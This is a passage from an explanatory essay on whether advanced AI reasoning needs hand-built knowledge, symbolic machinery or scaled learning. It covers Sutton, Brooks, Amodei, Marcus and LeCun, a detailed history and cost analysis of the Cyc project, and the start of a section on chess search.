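# Hand-built knowledge or learned representations: the dispute over what advanced AI reasoning needs

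## The positions: scaling, hand-built structure and learned world models

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, playing chess or proving theorems. Since the 1950s, researchers have taken two main approaches. Some wrote down human knowledge as facts and rules that a computer can apply. Others built systems that start with almost no knowledge and learn from examples. Learning systems now lead in most of the field. The best known are the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and much of their improvement has come from making the models larger.

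Researchers disagree about what machines still need to reason well. Some expect existing methods to reach and surpass human level with more computing power and data. Others think such systems will stay unreliable until people give them explicit mechanisms for handling symbols, and probably some starting knowledge of the world. A few reject both views and want a new kind of learning system that forms its own model of how the world behaves. The disagreement matters for forecasting as well as engineering, because it is much harder to predict when researchers will find a missing idea than when they will have a bigger computer.

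### Rules, training and search

Suppose a programmer wants a computer to decide whether a photograph shows a cat. The computer receives the photograph as a grid of numbers recording the brightness of each dot. A rule such as "if it has pointed ears, whiskers and a tail, it is a cat" is useless until somebody also writes rules for finding an ear in a grid of numbers. Even then, the rule would miss sleeping cats that hide their tails and breeds with folded ears, and it would classify a fox as a cat.

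Facts and rules of this sort, which people write into a system so that it need not learn them, are hand-built knowledge. They can include only what people are able to put into words. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) recounts how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors could not explain.

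The other way is to train a neural network. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum on through a simple curve. The last unit produces a score between 0 and 1 for "cat". With random weights the scores are worthless, so the programmer collects thousands of photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "not cat". For each one, a training program measures the error *E* between score and label, works out how *E* would change if each weight *w* were slightly larger, and moves every weight a small step *η* in the direction that reduces the error:

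*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*

After millions of such steps, the network scores new photographs well, even though nobody gave it rules about features such as ears. Its weights now turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called a learned representation, and pictures of cats produce similar lists.

People still chose the photographs, the labels and the wiring of the network. Some of those choices are inductive biases, meaning assumptions that make a learning system favour some solutions before it has seen any data. In convolution, a famous example, the designer makes the network apply the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture, so that it processes a cat in the left corner the same way as a cat in the right.

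An LLM learns in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. The network receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next word or piece of a word (a "token"). Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and the training program strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Scaling means doing all this with more computing power, data and parameters.

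Some reasoning must be exact, but learned representations are approximate. The expressions (3−2)−1 and 3−(2−1) look similar, for example, but the first equals 0 and the second equals 2. Symbol manipulation handles such cases by applying explicit rules to variables. The rule "If *y* is a parent of *x*, and *z* is a parent of *y*, then *z* is a grandparent of *x*" holds for every *x*, *y* and *z*. A system that combines a neural network with procedures of this kind is called neurosymbolic.

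Finally, a program can search, generating candidate answers and checking them. The difficulty is the number of candidates. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and with 20 cities he has about 6 × 10¹⁶. A useful search therefore needs a guide to which candidates are promising. People can write that guide by hand, or a network can learn it. The search procedure itself is hand-built machinery, but it is general and contains no facts about any particular subject. Much of the dispute comes from confusing hand-built machinery with hand-built knowledge.

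### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

The best-known argument for computation over human insight comes from Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his short blog post is an argument from the history of the field. It has four premises:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so that in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, massively more of it becomes available.
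2. Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their systems, and in the short term this always helps.
3. In the long run the gains level off and the built-in knowledge obstructs further progress. It eats up research time, people become attached to it, and it complicates programs in ways that leave them less able to use extra computation.
4. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to go on improving with computation, however much of it there is.

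Sutton concludes that breakthroughs will keep coming from scaled-up search and learning, and that researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity. He cites four cases. A program using deep search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Search and self-play brought similar success in Go some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

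Sutton argues against building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He writes that these belong to the outside world, whose complexity is endless, so a system should find them by itself. He does not oppose hand-built machinery as such, since one of the two methods he recommends is search, which people program. He also acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are human ideas about pictures.

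A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed that second point in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He observed that people designed convolution so that a network would not have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in the frame. Making it learn even that would, he thought, raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. He also discussed a network for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. People know that stop signs are red and see red as red in almost any light, but the network lacked this colour constancy. In Brooks's view, collecting a vast set of labelled pictures to teach it colour constancy is "just as much building knowledge in" as programming the colour stage directly. The human work has only moved into the labels, the architecture and the training regime.

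His other objections concern the resources that learning requires. People learn from a handful of examples, while networks can need billions, and only very large companies can pay for the training. Chips were also improving more slowly than before. A self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a brain. Special-purpose chips would save power, but they would tie the hardware to one kind of network and require more human design. Brooks's own lesson is to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

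Brooks is right that the ingenuity never went away, but he goes too far in claiming that labelling is just as much a way of building in knowledge. Someone can label a photograph "cat" without knowing or being able to say what makes it a cat. The doctors of the 1970s had to put their knowledge into words, and their program lost most of it in that step. Labels carry knowledge that nobody can articulate, which is a large part of why learning won. Computing power for AI still kept growing, in good part because companies bought far more chips. This supports Sutton's forecast, but it also tends to confirm Brooks's complaint about who could afford the computing power.

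### The laboratories' version, and Sutton's doubts about it

Inside the companies that build LLMs, a similar idea had been going round before Sutton's essay. Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, dates his memo "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" to 2017. He went through it from memory in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Clever new techniques matter little, on this view, and about seven things matter a lot:

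- the amount of raw computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning a reward for reaching a goal
- two further items that concern numerical stability, so that a very large training run does not break down

Amodei calls this "basically the same" as Sutton's hypothesis. The two are close, but they differ on data and search, and that difference turned out to matter. Two items on Amodei's list concern data and none concerns search, while Sutton names search and learning as the great methods and mentions huge training sets only in passing.

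Amodei cites the early language models as evidence. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices in roughly the right proportion. He sees reinforcement learning broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks, with scores that rise in a straight line against the logarithm of training time. Each doubling of training time therefore adds the same number of points, so equal gains require ever larger increases in training.

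Sutton criticized LLMs in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since all their training text came from people. He expects them to run out of such data and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would make LLMs another example of the bitter lesson.

This position rests on Sutton's view that a system knows something when it predicts what will happen, acts, and corrects itself against the result. An LLM in training predicts what a person would write. He argues that it has no goal in the world, and so no standard for the right thing to say, and that it does not learn from surprises once it is in use. His preferred agent has four parts: a policy that picks actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that represents the current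 situation, and a model that predicts what follows from each action. All four would keep learning as long as the agent runs.

Patel asked Sutton why one shouldn't start from an LLM, which already gets some answers right, and apply reinforcement learning on top. Models trained that way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, where the work is computation, but held that the empirical world has to be learned by acting in it. He added that one could always start from human knowledge, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. His reply to Patel is the weakest part of his case. The objection that LLMs have no goal fits text prediction but, as he half concedes, is a poor description of a model rewarded for correct proofs. He also said in the same conversation that the bitter lesson is an observation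 about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next. His point about learning while in use is harder to dismiss.

Patel later put a version of the objection to Amodei, asking why a system with a real capacity to learn would need purpose-built practice environments to master a spreadsheet. Amodei partly conceded the point, agreeing that it is a puzzle that models train on trillions of tokens when no human being sees trillions of words. But he said that people do not start blank, because evolution gave them much of what they start with, while language models begin as random weights. He suggested thinking of training as something between evolution and individual learning, and of what a model picks up within one long conversation as closer to learning on the job. The practice environments, in his account, are meant to produce general ability, as broad text did for GPT-2, rather than to cover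 every skill one by one.

### Marcus's programme

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also starts from the premise that humans come with innate equipment, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Replying directly to Sutton in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) argued that all of Sutton's examples come from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. No amount of self-play, on his account, prepares a system for a problem like the one the Apollo 13 crew faced when they had to improvise an air filter from what was on board.

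Marcus used GPT-2 as his example. Given a story about clothes left at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were now, it continued "at my mom's house". Given six frogs on a log, of which two leave and three join, it put the total at seventeen. Marcus argued that GPT-2 had no internal model of the situation to update as the story went on. Later LLMs answer questions like these easily, so the examples no longer support his argument. He could still be right about harder cases, and he proposed four ways to fix the problem.

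The first is a hybrid architecture that combines learning from data with symbol manipulation. Marcus holds that operations over variables are the only known way to extend a rule reliably to cases unlike the training data. He counts Google Search as an existing hybrid because it uses neural networks alongside a symbolic database of facts.

Next, Marcus calls for knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. He thinks machines must learn the vast majority of it, starting from a small built-in core, chiefly frameworks for space, time and causality. Critics most often get this part of his position wrong, taking him to want people to type in everything a machine should know. With Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, he had written out general axioms about containers, for example that a closed container completely surrounds an inner cavity. The axioms don't mention kettles, but a robot equipped with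 them, and with some way to connect them to what it sees, should still be able to work out that water leaves a lidded kettle only by the spout, even in a Victorian model whose spout is hidden under the handle. Marcus admitted that he knew of no system able to learn such axioms.

The third element is reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from general truths instead of memorising instances. Someone who knows that all humans are mortal does not need to memorise that Plato, Aristotle and Euripides were. Marcus treats the last element, which he calls cognitive models, as the centre of his proposal. A cognitive model is an internal record of who and what is in a situation, which the system updates as events unfold and uses for reasoning. Most researchers would now say "world model", meaning an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, especially after an action.

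Marcus puts space and objects at the centre of what a system should start with, which directly contradicts Sutton's advice in "The Bitter Lesson" never to build them in. Sutton, Marcus and Brooks all cite convolution. Sutton treats it as the little that remains after researchers discarded other built-in structure, while Marcus takes it as proof that one well-chosen assumption can help enormously. Marcus reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered networks), accepted convolution in a debate because it takes only "three lines of code" but was wary of adding much more. Marcus thinks minimising what is built in is the wrong goal. He wants the starting assumptions that make the rest easiest to learn, and sees no reason why they must be few.

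In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) again argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need", and they still find symbolic reasoning in large models unreliable. Their claim for hybrids is a little softer than Marcus's 2020 conjecture that hybrids were a prerequisite for robust intelligence. They now call hybrids the "most promising path", particularly for applications that need structured knowledge, explanations and trustworthiness, and they describe the field as a "broad church".

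Sutton's argument invites the objection that symbolic methods do not scale. In 2020 Marcus pointed to Google's database and to programs that verify hardware and software, and noted that nobody had proved adequate scaling impossible. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) gives more detail on probabilistic circuits, which are networks built for exact calculation with probabilities. Many calculations take time proportional to the size of the circuit, but the circuit can grow exponentially with the logical formula it encodes, and approximations that avoid this may lose accuracy or guarantees. This evidence is a fair defence against the claim that symbolic methods cannot scale, but it falls well short of what Sutton asks for, a method that keeps improving across subjects simply because more computation is available.

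### Can a network learn to use symbols?

In 2022 an exchange in the magazine *Noema* moved the argument from whether machines need symbols to where the ability to use them comes from. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the inventors of convolutional networks, wrote the opening essay, *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, with the philosopher Jacob Browning. They agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols but denied that people have to build in that ability. In their view, symbols are a cultural invention, like maps and rituals, which humans learned to use with general learning abilities, and a network can learn to use them too.

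Browning and LeCun also had a technical worry about hybrids. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. A hard-coded rule either applies or does not, so it provides no gradient and the training signal stops there. They thought that forcing all reasoning through such a module would create a bottleneck. As an example of the failures that critics collect, they described an image generator that sometimes drew a pink beagle when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel. Marcus sees such failures as a wall that deep learning cannot get past, while most deep-learning researchers see them as a hurdle. Browning and LeCun noted that predictions of a wall had always been wrong so far.

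Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), answered that they had conceded the main point, because a network that learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid. He said he had never claimed that a network without symbols at the start could not acquire them, only that either symbol manipulation is innate or something else innate, still undiscovered, makes it possible to learn. In support he cited his own experiments, in which infants picked up an abstract pattern of syllables and recognised it in new syllables. He also rejected the technical worry that symbols must rule out the slopes used in training. Logic tensor networks, for example, give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which training can adjust gradually, as Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) explains.

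Marcus then sorted systems into three groups: those that come with symbol manipulation installed, those that lack it but can acquire it from suitable training, and those that never fully acquire it. He put the deep learning of 2022 in the third group, with some caveats. Browning and LeCun expected networks to belong in the second. Evidence could settle this disagreement, except that both sides could claim the same result. If a plain network did learn reliable symbol manipulation, LeCun could say that nobody had to build it in, and Marcus could say that the network was a hybrid all along. Marcus had said in 2020 that symbol manipulation would be defeated if a network succeeded without any parts that corresponded to variables, bindings and operations. Checking for such parts means examining the network's internal workings, which is much harder than testing its performance.

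LeCun is nonetheless a critic of LLM scaling. The *Noema* essay dismissed the idea of reaching human-like intelligence "just by scaling up", and he has since left Meta to run a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, that takes a different approach. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he complained that a pure LLM produces one token after another and never searches for a good answer. He considers it a primitive form of search to generate many answers and pick the best, because the search is among strings of words. He wants a system that learns an abstract representation of a situation and, within it, predicts the next state from the present state and an action: *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The system could then plan by searching for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to the goal. He thinks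 building such a system will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs".

### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Much of the confusion comes from mixing three questions: who supplies the knowledge, who supplies the machinery, and whether the current method (training an LLM on text, then on feedback and checkable tasks) is enough when scaled up. Answering one does not settle the others.

| | Who supplies the knowledge? | Who supplies the machinery? | Is the present recipe enough when scaled? |
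|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | The system, from its own experience | People, but only general methods for search and learning | No. LLMs depend on human text and do not learn while in use |
| Brooks | Partly people, through labels or built-in stages such as colour constancy | People, who design each network and its training | Not asked about LLMs; in 2019 he called ever-larger training unsustainable |
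| Amodei | The training data, much of it human text | People, who supply a stable general network and a scalable objective | Almost certainly, with some doubt about tasks nobody can check |
| Marcus | Mostly learning, plus a built-in core about space, time and causality | Symbol manipulation, either built in or arising from something that is | No |
| LeCun | The system, by learning to predict what it observes | People design the modules and the search; symbol use is learned | No |

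Sutton, Marcus and LeCun all answer no in the last column, but each favors a different approach. Sutton told *Nature*, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is "probably a mistake", and LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. So if LLMs stopped improving, Marcus would be right about their limits but would still disagree with Sutton and LeCun about what to build instead. A program that combines an LLM with search and an automatic proof checker doesn't contradict Sutton's position in 2019, when he praised search, but it does count against the view that the network needs no help.

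Surveys have the same problem. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought a large amount of symbolic AI would be necessary. But "neural networks alone" covers much more than larger LLMs. LeCun's planned system is made of neural networks, so someone who shares his views could have answered yes while expecting LLM scaling to fail.

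## Cyc: forty years of writing common sense by hand

Cyc is the longest test of hand-built knowledge. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. It grew out of expert systems, a narrower kind of program that was then starting to make money for companies.

### Expert systems and their upkeep

An expert system combines a store of if-then rules about one subject with a general program, the inference engine, that applies them. Programmers got the rules by interviewing specialists about real cases and writing down the reasons they gave. They then tried the rules on new cases and took the mistakes back to the specialists. MYCIN, a 1970s program for identifying bacterial infections, used rules like "if the bacterium is round, grows in chains and takes a purple stain, it is probably a streptococcus".

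XCON, first called R1, was the great commercial success. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold VAX computers, each typically made up of about 90 components, and had to make sure that every order was complete and that the parts fitted together. DEC tried to write a conventional program for this and failed, so it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how his program took a purchase order, worked out which parts to add or substitute, and drew diagrams of how to arrange them. DEC's factories used it regularly from January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. DEC's experts sometimes disagreed about the best configuration, and writing the rules forced them to resolve those disagreements.

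DEC kept bringing out new products, and Middlesex University notes that the program needed expensive rewriting to stay in operation. A rule in such a system fires whenever its conditions match the working memory, the current list of facts about the order, and then changes that list. A new rule for a new disk drive can therefore set off or block old rules that its author has never read. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a later account of XCON, cites a 1987 paper about "coping with the problems of a very large rulebase".

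Expert systems also failed abruptly outside their subject. A medical program told that a rusty car had reddish spots could diagnose measles. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) attributed both this brittleness and the difficulty of expanding the systems to their lack of general knowledge, which people fall back on when their specialist knowledge runs out. General knowledge would also make a program easier to teach, because a person could add a new entry by copying a similar one and editing the differences. Lenat later compared entering knowledge by hand to priming a pump. Once people had entered enough, Cyc would start learning by reading, and eventually by running its own experiments.

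### How Cyc draws a conclusion

Most of the knowledge Cyc needed is missing from encyclopedias because their writers assume readers already have it. Lenat (1995) gave examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc, employed "ontologists" to find common-sense knowledge and formalise it. They searched ordinary text for places where the reader has to supply knowledge that the text leaves out. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Replacing "head" with "roof" makes "its" refer to the barn instead of the horse. To see this, the reader needs to know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The ontologist generalises the first fact to "animals have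 heads", then adds that an animal normally has only one head, that two animals don't share one, and that an animal keeps the same head for life. These rules all hold by default, which allows exceptions such as the hydra to be added.

Cyc first stored its knowledge in frames, which are tables of a thing's properties. Frames could not easily express a sentence like "Jane believes that Iran plans to...", so by the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a language based on higher-order logic. Statements in CycL can be about other statements as well as about things.

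Here is how an inference works, using an example from Lenat and Marcus. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Let *p* be the person, *d* the daughter and *e* the event. The input states that *d* is *p*'s daughter, that *p* sees *e*, that *e* is an act of walking by *d*, and that *d* had never walked before. Cyc also needs six common-sense rules. One of them, "people love their children", looks like this in logic:

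∀*x* ∀*y*: (Person(*x*) ∧ parent(*x*, *y*)) ⇒ loves(*x*, *y*)

Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The argument runs:

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so *p* loves *d*.
2. Anyone who sees an event knows who is doing what, so *p* knows that *d* is walking.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, so *p* has found out that *d* accomplished something significant.
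4. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so *p* is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so *p* is smiling.

Cyc works backwards by assuming that *p* is not smiling and combining this with the rules until it reaches a contradiction. Those steps are its answer to "Why?", and a person can check each one.

Cyc's weak point is that its rules are only usually true, and it often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held independently 99% of the time, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and ranks them, preferring specific ones to general ones. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in the city of Vitoria speak Basque. For a Spaniard named Fred who lives in Vitoria, Cyc would prefer the argument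 that he speaks Basque.

Some rules conflict because they belong to different settings. Cyc stores each assertion in a microtheory, a context with its own background assumptions. Jedi can exist in the *Star Wars* microtheory but not in the real-world one without contradiction. Microtheories also make assertions shorter, since those in the 2023 microtheory don't each have to begin with "In the year 2023". By 2023, Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories.

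The remaining problem was speed, because a general theorem prover can in principle apply any rule in CycL but was far too slow. The team therefore stored each assertion in several redundant forms and wrote a fast, specialised inference engine for each form. To check whether Austin is in the Milky Way, the general prover might have to follow dozens of "is located in" links, whereas a specialised engine works out all such chains ahead of time and looks up the answer. Cyc had 20 of these engines in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow for a new application, the team showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided such cumbersome steps, and often turned the reply into another engine. About ten years before the 2023 paper, Lenat noticed that more than a million calls in a row to the general prover had timed out. He quietly switched it off, with no effect except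 that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

This complicates the claim in "The Bitter Lesson" that search improves with computation. Computers became much faster over Cyc's lifetime, yet general search through its rules never became useful, because the number of possible chains of rules grows so quickly and Cyc had not learned which ones were promising. People had to build many of the reasoning engines by hand, as well as the knowledge. Some of these engines, such as the one that balances chemical equations, are knowledge about a subject written as a program.

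### What it cost

In 1985, Lenat and colleagues estimated that encoding a one-volume desk encyclopedia would take about 150 person-years, and they gave themselves roughly a decade to do it. Such an encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, and they assumed that one person could encode a paragraph a day, a rate they called conservative.

The work took far more than that. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a history of the project based on archival research, puts the total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat and Marcus also give 2,000 person-years, spread over four decades, for "tens of millions" of assertions. That is about 13 times the labour of the original estimate. Taking a person-year as 2,000 hours, the averages are:

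- $200 million ÷ 30 million ≈ $6.70 per assertion
- 4 million hours ÷ 30 million ≈ 8 minutes per assertion

These numbers are rough because Cycorp published little, and Liu had to piece the totals together from talks, press reports and marketing material. If the true count were 20 million, each assertion would have cost $10 and taken 12 minutes. The dollars come from four decades, and the labour may include work on engines and for customers as well as writing assertions.

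A bigger problem is that some assertions take much longer to write than others. Lenat's team once estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes to elicit, write, debug and test. At that rate, 30 million rules would have needed 20,000 person-years, ten times the reported total, so much of the knowledge base must have been far quicker to write. In a database about terrorism that Cycorp built in the 2000s, a lightly trained specialist could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, such as the year a group was founded. But Lenat and Marcus describe almost all of Cyc's assertions as general rules of thumb, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless better tools made the ontologists about ten times faster. Liu estimates that a new assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and $0.70 after 2015. Cyc's existing knowledge may have begun to make new knowledge easier to add, but Liu also suggests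 that a company's existing business rules are easier to formalise than common sense.

However, a good general rule can replace many specific ones. Cyc would have needed on the order of 100 million rules to record that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. The ontologists instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule: assume that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other. The cost per assertion is therefore a poor guide to the cost per usable fact.

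Cyc's trend over time is worse than its averages. By Liu's figures, the number of assertions doubled about every six years, much more slowly than computing power grew. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell, because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer.

### Why the pump never started

Around 1991, Lenat expected Cyc to reach a break-even point in 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts, after which it would learn faster by reading than from people. In 2001, he expected it to have 100 million assertions by 2007. In 2016, when a company called Lucid set out to sell the technology, he cited "the doneness of Cyc" in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*. Liu finds no sign that Cyc ever began to learn by itself and concludes that the project failed.

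One possible explanation is that Cyc still had too little knowledge. This fits Lenat's theory, but by 2015 Cyc held about 15 million assertions and had passed the threshold he had named. The 1985 paper had also proposed a better test, which was to measure how many common-sense entries the team had to add for each new encyclopedia article. The number was then in the dozens, and Lenat and colleagues guessed that it would drop to about 0.1 after the first few thousand articles. They wrote that if it did not, that would itself be an interesting finding about common sense. Outsiders cannot tell how far the number fell. Ernest Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do.

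The best evidence for Lenat's view comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where Cyc answered doctors' questions about heart patients. People had to write about 120,000 new assertions for the project, but Lenat said 95% of the assertions Cyc used in its answers were already in its knowledge base. If he was right, general knowledge did carry over to a new subject, as he had predicted.

A second possibility is that logic was the wrong way to represent the knowledge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, but treats how to encode it as a separate question. The 1985 paper shows how hard encoding can be. The statement "grebes have small wings" turned out to have six meanings. For example, the wings could be small compared with a metre stick, the wings of other aquatic birds, or the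 rest of the grebe. The intended meaning, which human readers understand without listing the alternatives, was that grebes have a lower ratio of wing to body than other aquatic birds. The team had to create a separate kind of entry for each meaning.

CycL's precision makes Cyc's arguments checkable, but it also kept Cyc from learning. To learn from a sentence, Cyc first had to translate it into CycL, which meant resolving every ambiguity. The translation never became reliable, and Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc often didn't understand ordinary language well enough. This is the most convincing explanation for why Cyc never came to learn on its own by reading, since plenty of text was available.

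Some common sense, possibly much of it, cannot be written down. Lenat and Marcus allow that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, and the 1985 plan left out visual scenes. But the rule about peanut butter is easy to write down once someone has thought of it, and thinking of it is the hard part. Cyc once derived that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue, because its rules stated that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape. A person who sees that mistake can fix it quickly, but no one can list all such rules in advance.

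LLMs don't need anyone to list common sense by hand. People rarely state it in writing, but they rely on it in almost every sentence, and a network that learns to predict those sentences picks up a lot of it. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus thought LLMs were seriously handicapped because text leaves so much common sense unstated. For example, hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, and ChatGPT answered wrongly when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes it. Leading models now answer such questions easily, so ordinary text evidently contains more unstated common sense than Lenat and Marcus supposed.

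Cyc's defenders deny that the effort was wasted. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later became a Google Fellow, says in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways to represent context and organise hierarchies, have affected most people's lives. Cycorp's clients included the CIA and Goldman Sachs. Liu answers that the known commercial uses relied on standard methods that firms such as Oracle and IBM also sold, and finds no evidence that common sense gave Cycorp an edge. Because so much of the work was secret, this lack of evidence does not establish that there was no edge. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research possibly because it was a closed system. Secrecy could explain why other researchers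 ignored Cyc, but not why Cycorp, which had full access, could not get it to learn.

### Language models as authors

Lenat died in August 2023, a month after he and Marcus finished their proposal to join Cyc to LLMs. They wanted each system to make up for the other's weaknesses. Cyc could check an LLM's claims, explain them step by step, and generate millions of true statements for LLMs to train on. An earlier project with the Cleveland Clinic had paired Cyc with statistics instead of an LLM. Statistical analysis of patients' genomes produced many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. For each one, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it, for example from a mutation through a protein to early osteoporosis. These chains often predicted something else, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level, that researchers could look up in the patient records.

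The proposal addresses Cyc's labour problem by having LLMs write the CycL. In a trial, GPT-3 translated a question asking the listener about touching something blue in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked impressive at first, but it made the date the subject of "touch", left out the listener and misused several CycL terms. Lenat and Marcus thought such a draft might still be easier for Cyc to turn into correct CycL than the English sentence alone. Cyc would check whether it could already prove or disprove each drafted statement.

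They also proposed a way to train the translator. Cyc can already turn its own assertions into stilted but readable English. An LLM would translate that English back into CycL, and its output would be checked against the original assertion, so every mistake could become a training example without anyone having to label it.

Later models write formal languages much better than GPT-3 did, so syntax errors are less of a concern than errors in content. A draft assertion can be syntactically correct and still be false, too general, or in the wrong microtheory. Software can reject a draft that contradicts what Cyc already contains, but it cannot catch a plausible error about something new. Cycorp had a person check every assertion for correctness, generality and placement.

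If an LLM could draft all 30 million assertions without human labour, checking them at one minute each would still take a person 250 years of work. That is an eighth of the labour Cyc used, but more than Lenat estimated in 1985 for the whole project. One minute is probably optimistic, since researchers who worked with a version of Cyc found that choosing the right microtheory alone could easily take a trained ontologist several minutes. At five minutes per assertion, checking would take 1,250 person-years, so most of the labour would have moved from writing to checking.

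An obvious objection to this plan is that an LLM that can write Cyc's knowledge base might make Cyc unnecessary. The best reply is that once a person corrects an assertion in the knowledge base, it stays corrected, while an LLM can repeat a mistake the next time someone asks. Having people check the assertions is worth the effort where errors have serious consequences and the subject is small. At five minutes each, checking the 120,000 assertions for the Cleveland Clinic would take about five person-years.

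## Chess and Go: hand-written knowledge against search and self-play

Chess programmers can test a new rule by playing thousands of games with it and thousands without it, whereas Lenat's team had no simple way to tell whether a new rule made Cyc better. Board games are therefore a good place to see which hand-built parts programmers keep as computers get faster.

### Search and evaluation

Suppose a chess player can either capture a pawn with the queen or make a quiet move. A program looks at the opponent's replies and scores each resulting position in pawns, from the player's point of view:

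- After the capture, the score is −8 if the opponent takes the queen and +1 if the opponent overlooks it.
- After the quiet move, the score is 0 or +0.5, depending on the reply.

The opponent will choose whichever reply is worst for the player, so the capture is worth −8, the quiet move is worth 0, and the program plays the quiet move. Programmers call this minimax search. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning saves much of the work. Once the program has scored the quiet move at 0, it can reject the capture as soon as it finds the reply that wins the queen, without checking the other replies.

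A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so three moves by each side already give 30⁶, or about 730 million, sequences. Since no program can search to the end of most games, it has to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning. The evaluation function makes that estimate. Traditionally it was a weighted sum:

*v* = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + *w*₃*φ*₃ + …

Each *φ* is a feature that somebody thought of, such as material, pawn structure or king safety, and each *w* is the weight given to that feature. The features are the program's hand-built knowledge, separate from its search machinery, which is also hand-built.

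### Deep Blue had both

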